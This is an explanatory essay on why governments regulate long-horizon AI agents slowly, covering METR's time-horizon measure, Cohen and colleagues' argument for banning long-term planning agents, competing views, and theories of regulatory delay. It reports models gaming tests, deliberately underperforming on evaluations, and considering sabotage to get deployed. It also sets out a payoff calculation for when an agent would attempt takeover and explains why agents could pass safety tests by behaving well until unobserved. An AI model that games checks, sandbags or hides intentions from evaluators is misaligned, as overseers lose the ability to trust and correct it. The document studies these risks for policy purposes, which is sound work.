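# Why policymakers address the risks of long-horizon AI agents, and what delays regulation

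## What long-horizon AI agents are and how they could be regulated

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to achieve a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner, with limited human supervision. Companies sell agents that write software, deal with customers and run errands online, and the most capable now finish work that would take a skilled person days. Since at least 2024, some researchers have warned that agents that plan well over long periods could escape human control. Governments have been slow to write rules for such agents, and observers disagree about how much of the delay is a failure and how much is reasonable caution.

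### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent carries out a task itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with hacking. A chatbot can suggest tactics or write snippets of code for a human hacker, while an agent could plan and carry out the whole intrusion from a single instruction. Experts don't agree on where chatbots end and agents begin, so the report treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when its goal is more complex, its environment is more open-ended, it makes and revises its own plan, and it acts directly instead of advising someone.

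Turning a chatbot into an agent takes only a small technical step. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and "scaffolding", a fairly simple program wrapped around the model. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt, turns the answer into a command (such as clicking a button or running code), executes it, and feeds the result back as the next prompt. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. The same model can therefore power a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

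Google previewed an agent in May 2024 with the example of returning a pair of shoes. The user types one sentence, and the agent searches their email for the receipt, copies the order number, fills in the shop's return form and books a pickup. Suppose the form asks for a reason, and return postage is free for "defective" but costs eight dollars for "changed my mind". An agent told to keep costs down might choose "defective", leaving the shop to pay. Each step would look fine, and the user would see a message that the courier will come on Thursday. Only someone who compared the form with the shoes would notice the false claim.

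Now suppose the shop hands its whole returns desk to an agent for a month. This would be a long-horizon agent, meaning one that plans and acts over many steps, for hours, days or longer, before a person checks the result. Far more happens between checks, so later work builds on early mistakes. Many of the agent's actions affect customers, couriers and suppliers who never chose to deal with an agent. It is also harder to say what a supervisor should look at. Refusing one refund, rewording one line of the returns policy and delaying one supplier's payment may each be defensible, but together they amount to a plan that nobody at the shop approved. A manager who reviews each step separately could approve them all without noticing the plan.

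Early agents also failed because of the length of their tasks. At the 2024 workshop, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small error rates compound over many steps. In an example from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of twenty steps only 36% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, but better agents do. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported the same pattern across many tasks. Agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, which made task length a natural measure of progress.

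### How METR measures the time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time-horizon chart has become the best-known picture of how fast agents are improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure used in the chart, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

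METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally METR plots success against task length and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which one can write as:

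P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*. Requiring an 80% chance instead gives a shorter horizon.

The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. METR initially estimated the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

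The horizon measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, based on how long that work would take a person. Readers often confuse it with the length of time an agent can run unattended. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An operator can leave an agent with a two-hour horizon running for a week, but it will fail at much of what it tries.

The first published trend, from March 2025, showed the horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure again, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to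 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from the technology publication The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month doubling time.

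The direction of the trend is much better established than the highest individual estimates. Metavert lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at about 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours; at 80% success the figure drops to about 3.1 hours. METR warned that its January tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, only five had timings from real people, and most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Cheating makes horizons harder still to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these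 estimates.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also raises a statistical objection to reading the chart as steady progress. Its re-analysis of the 228 tasks found that, for AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises again beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 stood at under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, at an hour. Leading models therefore made the easier gains in the two years between those releases, and later growth has been on harder tasks.

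There is a separate dispute over how far the gains carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations in the November update. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, he put the real horizon at around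 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. Those longer estimates were extrapolated from another index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, Hong's results and METR's evaluation-design test also suggest that models are less capable at ordinary work than their time horizons imply.

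The chart measures only how hard a well-specified technical task can be before agents fail at it half the time. It does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out, or how many jobs AI could displace. Harm depends at least as much on what an operator lets the agent access, so even an agent with a short horizon can do a lot of damage if it can use a company's bank account.

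### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by an agent's mistake. The library book is one example, and a month of wrongly refused refunds is a more expensive one. Longer horizons make accidents worse because more time passes before anyone notices, but once someone does, they can stop the agent and start repairing the damage.

Misuse occurs when an agent does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. Toner and colleagues name scammers and cybercriminals as likely beneficiaries. Criminals can delegate to capable agents the work they would still have to do themselves with a chatbot, which lets them run many schemes at once.

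Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was outside METR's direction, but METR could see it and end the test, so it was not loss of control. It would be loss of control if an agent copied itself to computers its operator could not reach. Some researchers argue that skill at long-term planning could by itself cause loss of control, and that safety tests might not reveal the danger beforehand.

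An event can move from one category to another. Misuse becomes loss of control, for example, if a hacker releases an agent on purpose and then cannot call it back. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. Better engineering reduces accidents, while policing and access controls reduce misuse. Loss of control requires measures that take effect before the agent runs, because people may be unable to intervene afterwards.

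### The tools a government has

Governments already use all of the following for other products and industries. The table runs roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Tool | How it would apply to an agent |
|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | An official body publishes good practice, such as asking a person before any payment, and developers choose whether to follow it. |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers publish their safety tests and tell an agency when an agent causes harm or gets around a control, so that events like those of July and August 2026 leave an official record. |
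| Testing before release | The developer or a government laboratory runs the agent through long tasks in a closed environment before customers get it. |
| Liability | A person whom the agent harms can sue its user, its developer or both. |
| Licensing | A company needs a permit to build or operate agents above a certain capability, and an agency can withdraw the permit. |
| Shutdown powers | An official can order a company to halt an agent, which works only if the company can find and stop every running copy. |
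| Bans | The law forbids a class of agents outright, or keeps agents out of particular uses. |

Liability needs the fewest new rules and institutions, because courts already handle negligence claims. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, explains that a claimant must prove that there was a harm, that a particular party was responsible, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Agents make each of these harder to prove. A customer of the returns desk may never learn that an agent turned down her refund. Even if she does, it may be unclear who was responsible, because one company may have trained the model and another may have written the scaffolding, while the shop gave the instructions. And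 if nobody could have predicted what the agent did, it is hard to say what reasonable care would have required. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it was careful, so the claimant would not have to prove a lack of care but would still have to prove the harm and who was responsible.

Interface's own proposal borrows from British law on self-driving cars, which makes the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the car drives itself. The brief sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the user keeps most of the liability, and it shifts towards the developer as the user's real control shrinks. Mandatory logs of agents' actions would help courts work out who had control at the time.

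Whichever tool a legislature picks, it has to specify which systems the rule covers. Many proposals single out frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. That group changes every few months, so a statute needs a more stable criterion. A common choice is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is fairly easy to apply because developers can measure the computation before anyone knows what the model can do. However, it doesn't account for the scaffolding, the tools or how long the operator lets the system run, so a chatbot and a month-long agent built on the same model fall on the same side of the threshold.

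In the United States, policymakers also have to settle whether the federal government or the states write the rules. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a federal standard as a floor, which lets states require more, or as a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling would give developers one set of duties nationwide instead of up to fifty. But if the federal duties were light, it would also replace stricter state rules with weak ones.

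## The argument for regulating these agents before harm appears

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page paper published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued for banning developers from building highly capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs). No LTPA that capable existed yet. Michael Cohen is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most senior researchers in AI. An LTPA is a program designed to make plans and rank them by its estimate of how well each would serve a goal over a long period. Weak systems can also meet this definition, but the ban would cover only LTPAs that might be able to escape human control.

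### From reward to takeover

The argument starts from reinforcement learning, a method of training systems to pursue long-term goals. A program called the agent takes actions and receives observations and a number called the reward. It learns which actions lead to more reward and picks its next actions accordingly. In one of the article's examples, a developer uses money as the reward and trains an agent to maximise profit on an online retail site.

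The argument is that the agent picks whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward over the long run. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so an agent that plans well enough, and has the opportunity, can expect more reward by taking that power away from them. Because people will release only an agent that passes their safety tests, it can also expect more reward by behaving well until the tests end.

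An agent trained to run a shop might pursue its reward signal instead of running the shop. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) gave a formal reason for this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explained it on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between zero and one. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed: either a good world produces high reward, or a high number in front of the camera does. If the agent holds a card with a "1" on it up to the camera, the reward rises, as the second hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

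The result depends on several assumptions, which Cohen listed in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and to seek out information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own inputs would benefit it, and trying this out must not have large drawbacks. A takeover also has to be possible from the agent's position. Cohen's claim was about what an agent that met all these conditions would probably do, not about which agents companies are likely to build.

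By the same reasoning, an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum can improve its prospects only by making an interruption less likely. That likelihood never falls to zero, so the agent can always use more energy to reduce it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, describes the resulting catastrophe, in which people lose the competition for energy until they have none left to grow food.

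### A worked example

A little notation shows what the argument depends on. Let *N* be the number of days of future reward that the agent counts, with a reward between 0 and 1 each day. While people are in charge, the agent expects an average of *c* per day, which is below 1 because people sometimes withhold reward. A takeover attempt needs *k* days of preparation, during which the agent earns nothing, and succeeds with probability *p*. Success brings a reward of 1 on every remaining day. After a failure, people switch the agent off and it earns nothing more. Then, as long as *N* is larger than *k*:

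expected reward from complying = cN

expected reward from attempting a takeover = p(N − k)

An attempt is better when *p* is greater than cN / (N − k). The table uses invented numbers, with *c* = 0.9 and *k* = 30 days.

| Days that count (N) | Chance of success (p) | Reward from complying | Reward from attempting a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 900 | 485 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 900 | 921.5 |

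With 1,000 days at stake, the attempt is better for the agent than complying if its chance of success is above about 93%. Withholding reward more often lowers this threshold, to about 52% if *c* falls to 0.5. Complying is always better for an agent with almost no chance of success, so the good behaviour of weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

The horizon also matters. In the top row, even an agent that is nearly certain to succeed gains nothing by trying, because the benefits would arrive after the ten days that count. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a theoretical design based on a similar idea. As Cohen described it to the Center for AI Policy, the agent works in a sealed room with a person and counts only the reward from the current episode. The episode ends before the person can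 open the door, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward the agent is maximising. The paper shows, given one formal assumption, that the agent eventually learns this and so has no incentive to shape the outside world. The design's commercial drawback is that an agent in a sealed room cannot deal with customers minute by minute.

But the result depends mainly on the first assumption, that the agent chooses actions by their long-run reward. Once an agent does this, and counts a reward it has tampered with as a reward, the table follows by arithmetic. If a trained system chooses in some other way, the inequality still holds but no longer predicts what the system will do.

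### Why passing a test proves little

Suppose people spend the first 100 days testing the agent in a closed environment where no takeover can succeed, and switch it off if it tries. Attempting a takeover during the test earns the agent nothing, while waiting earns it an expected 90 and lets it try later. So an agent that would seize control given the chance behaves the same during the test as one that never would.

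If safe and dangerous agents all pass a test, the result doesn't help a regulator tell them apart. If she thought beforehand that one agent in ten was dangerous, she should still think so. If half of the dangerous agents failed to recognise the test and misbehaved, the dangerous share among those that passed would drop from 10% to about 5%. So tests have some value as long as they fool some dangerous agents. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that he worries this could end abruptly. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that a trick works on the best agents available, and none of those papers would apply to agents that see through it. A more realistic test would give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, notes that the agent might take it.

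In 2024, the concern that AI models could undermine tests of their capabilities was mostly theoretical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes experiments that bear on this concern. In some, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the questions might be a test, and it considered sabotaging its answers so that OpenAI would deploy it. By August 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models could often detect a test, and their habit of exploiting loopholes had become a leading concern among people who write evaluations.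 METR ran into the loophole problem with GPT-5.6 Sol that June.

These findings support the claim about tests much better than the claim about takeover. A model can detect that it is being tested without having a plan for what to do afterwards. In several of the experiments, the researchers created the conflict themselves, for instance by telling a model to achieve its goal "at all costs".

### Who decides what is "sufficiently capable"

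If no test can show that a potentially dangerous agent is safe, the remaining option is not to build it. Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would also have to report to the government so officials could spot unlawful projects. The ban would last until researchers could verify that such an agent was safe, and Cohen expects the rules to loosen as the science improves.

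A law of this kind has to define "sufficiently capable". The article proposes that regulators treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. The threshold remains open. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) points out that training compute is the article's only specific criterion. When the Center for AI Policy asked for a number, Cohen suggested a limit of 10 to the 20-something operations, or maybe 10 to the 30-something, two figures that could differ by a factor of ten billion. He was clearer about the procedure, in which experts would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape, then estimate what resources and training could produce them. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because in his view even a perfect imitator would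 not act in radically superhuman ways.

This gives the decision to a regulator who cannot settle it by experiment. Capability tests can mislead her if models underperform on purpose. Developers know more about their systems than she does, and they stand to gain financially from a high threshold. Independent scientists would not give her a single answer either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found it difficult to assess when a model is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory, partly because capabilities may combine in ways nobody yet understands. Cohen accepts that any threshold set now would cover some harmless agents. He thinks better research could reduce that number, but that it is too risky for governments to wait for it.

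Competition is also a problem. In a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) discussed several ways to train agents without the incentive to take over. These include imitation, the short horizon of the sealed room, and pessimism, in which the agent judges each action by the worst outcome it considers plausible. All of them seem unavoidably to make the system less capable, so a company that adopted one when its competitors did not would be selling a weaker product. He concluded that countries would need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. In the 2024 interview, he had suggested treaties or limits on other countries' access to the necessary hardware. He had also conceded that a law strong enough to solve the problem might first need more careful academic scrutiny, and named export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests as possible interim steps.

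### Rules that tighten as agents improve

Six weeks after the LTPA article, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a broader plan by 25 authors, three of whom had also co-written the earlier article. The paper said that governments' existing initiatives barely addressed autonomous systems. It called for laws whose requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Politicians who disagree about the pace of AI could in principle agree on such a law, since those who expect slow progress would also expect the strictest requirements never to take effect.

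The plan puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will stay within limits the government has set. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Weak systems would meet the requirement fairly easily, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do much. For systems that might get around human control, governments should be ready to require licences, restrict autonomy in important roles and halt development.

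For the most capable agents, this could amount to a ban. If Cohen is right that nobody knows how to make them safe, no developer could produce the safety case. Unlike a ban, though, it would require the developer, not the regulator, to resolve the uncertainty, and other agents could go ahead in the meantime. The trigger is a weak point because someone has to measure whether AI has reached a milestone, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues themselves hold that current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore ask for large safety margins, which would again restrict some harmless systems.

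Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, criticizes compute thresholds, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, for covering only training. Agents gain much of their reasoning ability from computation while they run, for example by searching through many possible plans before acting, so an agent could become far more capable without crossing the threshold.

Osogami argues that counting computation at run time would not solve the problem. Some models reason with much less computation than others. Several copies of an agent can work on one problem in parallel, perhaps for operators who do not know about each other. A single run is also hard to define, because an agent can store its results and pick them up later. And an agent that keeps learning can absorb the results of a long search and then reach the same answer with very little computation.

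He would instead limit how many actions an agent can take before a person has to step in. The regulator would raise the limit one action at a time, permitting sequences of *T* actions once experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 carries very low risk. A developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. For the shop's returns desk, the list might include sending emails and issuing refunds up to a certain amount. If sequences of up to 99 actions had proved very low-risk, the agent could take 100 before a manager had to review its work. Internal reasoning steps would not have to count toward the limit, since they do not affect the outside world.

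This approach separates a chatbot from a month-long agent built on the same model, which a compute threshold cannot do. But its evidence comes from watching agents behave well over shorter sequences, and an agent planning to cause harm later would also behave well over those. Osogami himself describes agents that might act harmlessly until a certain date, by which time their developers have deployed them. He also acknowledges that sequence length is a rough measure of danger, and he has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance. The limit would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as he intends. It would also remove much of what companies are selling, because customers pay for long-horizon agents so that they can leave them to work unsupervised.

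### Whether today's systems seek reward at all

Eleven days after the LTPA article appeared, *Existential risks from AI* (2024), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, disputed the first step of the article's argument, that an agent trained with rewards will be motivated to seek reward. In psychology, a reward is whatever makes a response more likely to recur. The animal or machine does not have to value the reward or seek more of it. An agent rewarded for setting profitable prices might set profitable prices and leave the reward counter alone. Engineers could build a system that sought reward for its own sake, but the post argues that it would be no better at its task and might be worse, because it could pursue other sources of reward.

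Cohen grants part of this. He told the Center for AI Policy that chatbots are strong mainly because they imitate human text, and he called them reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". But he expects the assumption to fit better as agents improve. An agent that is open-minded about what might bring reward, and looks for it, should do better in a complicated world than one with fixed habits, so developers who want competent agents would tend to end up with reward-seekers. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, likewise treats the incentive to tamper as arising under particular conditions, which researchers can study.

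Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the blog post's account of training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training by reward had given it a goal that merely coincided with reward during training. This is not very comforting, because the agent still pursued something its designers had not intended. Such a mistake could also lead to loss of control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues assume only that a capable system has acquired some undesirable goal, and that money, influence and freedom from human intervention would help it reach that goal.

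The objection therefore seriously weakens the derivation in the LTPA article, but it weakens the broader worry much less. The broader worry is harder to assess, however, because nobody can calculate a system's expected payoffs without knowing its goals, so we can't make a table like the one above for it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society but is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous entity that people may fail to contain.

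Their main argument is that AI changes the economy slowly. A new AI method has no economic effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them, which took decades with electricity. The process is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could extend their use only as fast as safety allowed. Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but their use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

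If they are right, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond. In the worked example, *p* depends on both the agent's skill and what people connect it to, so cautious hospitals and banks would keep *p* low. On this view, governments should therefore reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. Drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan judged the world's preparations for catastrophic risk to be unfinished but on track.

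Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulation. They credit existing rules, such as the supervision of medical devices, with slowing risky uses, and they want new rules when AI enters other high-stakes areas. Their model is the limits on automated trading that followed the 2010 "flash crash". A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, writes that their argument does not apply to laws on harms that generative AI causes now, such as deepfakes.

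AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast. It argues against six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control would be enough even if a system's goals were wrong. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. But these figures again count users, not hours, so they do not settle how quickly AI will spread. Growth in METR's time horizon does not settle it either, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods may improve quickly.

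The deeper disagreement is about where the danger arises. For Narayanan and Kapoor, risk comes mainly from deployment, so slow deployment protects against it. In the LTPA argument, an agent needs only the ability and an opportunity to escape, and it might find that opportunity on its developer's own computers before any customer adopts it. Competition could also erode the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues expected companies and armies to cut back on expensive human checks for fear of falling behind.

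### Acting before the evidence is in

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, takes a position between banning agents and treating them as normal. Its paper *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* advises governments to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. It mainly suggests sandboxes and testbeds, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and sets out a research agenda of 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones. When the paper came out, problems with reliability and security were slowing the adoption of agents, which Partnership on AI believed gave policymakers time to prepare.

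The history of compute thresholds supports this advice. In 2024, training compute was a sensible measure of a model's capability. Developers then found they could make large gains by letting models compute for longer at run time, and a law with a fixed training threshold would have begun to miss capable systems. However, a sandbox is itself a kind of test. It can show how often an agent reserves the wrong book or falls for a scam, but it is much less informative about an agent that recognises the sandbox.

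Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Major legislation typically takes years to draft and bring into force, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

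The report's findings show how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require, partly because agents failed at long tasks. Its evidence stopped in December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By November 2026, they succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person a working week. The two figures use different standards of success, so comparing them overstates the change. Still, a legislature that had relied on agents failing at long tasks would have needed to reconsider within the year.

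Waiting improves the evidence about most hazards, but it may not do so for the danger attributed to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). As more cars are driven, crash statistics accumulate, and a legislature can see whether its fears were justified. Capable agents, however, would be expected to have a clean test record if they were safe or if they were dangerous and could recognise a test. After years of reassuring results, legislators could therefore still have no better idea of the risk.

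Legislators would understandably hesitate to act on this argument. A ban would certainly hurt some companies and customers, who can describe the harm at a hearing, while its benefit would be preventing something that has never happened. Legislators also have good reason to distrust an argument that gives no weight to reassuring evidence, because the same reasoning could justify banning almost any technology whose dangers someone could describe as hidden. They can reasonably ask for support that does not depend on agents passing tests, such as evidence that training produces reward-seekers or that agents have become capable of escaping.

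Scientists have not given policymakers a clear answer. Cohen complained to the Center for AI Policy that many academics avoided his argument without finding fault in it. Some dismissed it as speculation, and others replied that they were more concerned about a different risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, examined the evidence and found only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control. It treats this result as a question of how regulators should prioritize their limited staff and money, and recommends further research. Official bodies already differ in their priorities. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and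 nuclear weapons.

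## Theories of why governments act late on new technology

Regulation often comes late even when scientists agree about a danger, so their disagreement over agents cannot fully explain the delay. Scholars of technology, law and politics proposed other explanations long before companies began selling AI agents. Their theories make different predictions about agents, so they can be checked against what governments have done.

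### The Collingridge dilemma

A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but at that stage nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the usual reason the effects are hard to know early. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only after people turn them into products, use them widely and come to depend on them.

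Collingridge illustrated the point with cars. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Parliament could have shaped the industry almost as it liked at the time, but it could not have foreseen suburbs where people need a car.

A shop that hands its returns desk to an AI agent for a month can easily take the work back. After three years this is harder, because the staff who knew the job have left and the suppliers may have their own agents that deal only with the shop's agent. The software stays fairly easy to change, since the developer can still update the model overnight, but the staffing and supplier arrangements do not. Models that anyone can download are even harder to change, because no government can recall the copies.

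If Collingridge is right, officials should understand agents better each year but also find them more expensive to regulate. Their early rules should often address the wrong problem, as the royal commission did with dust. The theory would be weaker if officials had clearly foreseen a harm and had cheap ways to prevent it, yet did nothing, because ignorance would not explain the delay. It would also be weaker if a government imposed strict limits after agents had spread widely and faced little cost or resistance in doing so.

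The dilemma also depends on the assumption that governments learn by waiting. If Cohen is right that a dangerous long-term planning agent would pass its safety tests, governments that wait would lose control without learning much.

### The pacing problem

Law can also fall behind a technology whose dangers everyone understands. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described this "pacing problem" in a 2011 book that he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that it occurs because legislators write statutes as if technology stood still, and because the institutions that could update those statutes have become slower.

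The European Union's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, allows a rough calculation of how much can change during a delay. If agents' time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *D* months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(D/d)

The answer depends heavily on which of METR's doubling times one uses. The table includes a figure from METR's January revision that covers only models released since 2024.

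| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth over 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original trend, 2019 to 2025 | 4.9 times |
| 131 days | January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 13 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 22 times |
| 89 days | January 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 45 times |

The latest figure, which Faisal reported from METR's November update, is 3.6 months. If the leading agents had a horizon of one working week when METR published that update, their horizon would be about 11 working weeks at the latest rate, or between three and four at the original one, by the time the European rules apply about a year later.

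These figures depend on the doubling continuing at a steady rate. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. METR warns that small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so the past trend is little help in predicting when growth might stop.

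Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects METR's time horizon estimates much more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for this uncertainty. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that inflates every horizon equally doesn't change the growth factor. However, even a 10% error in the doubling time would change 22-fold growth to anywhere from 16-fold to 31-fold. The analyst also could not check whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

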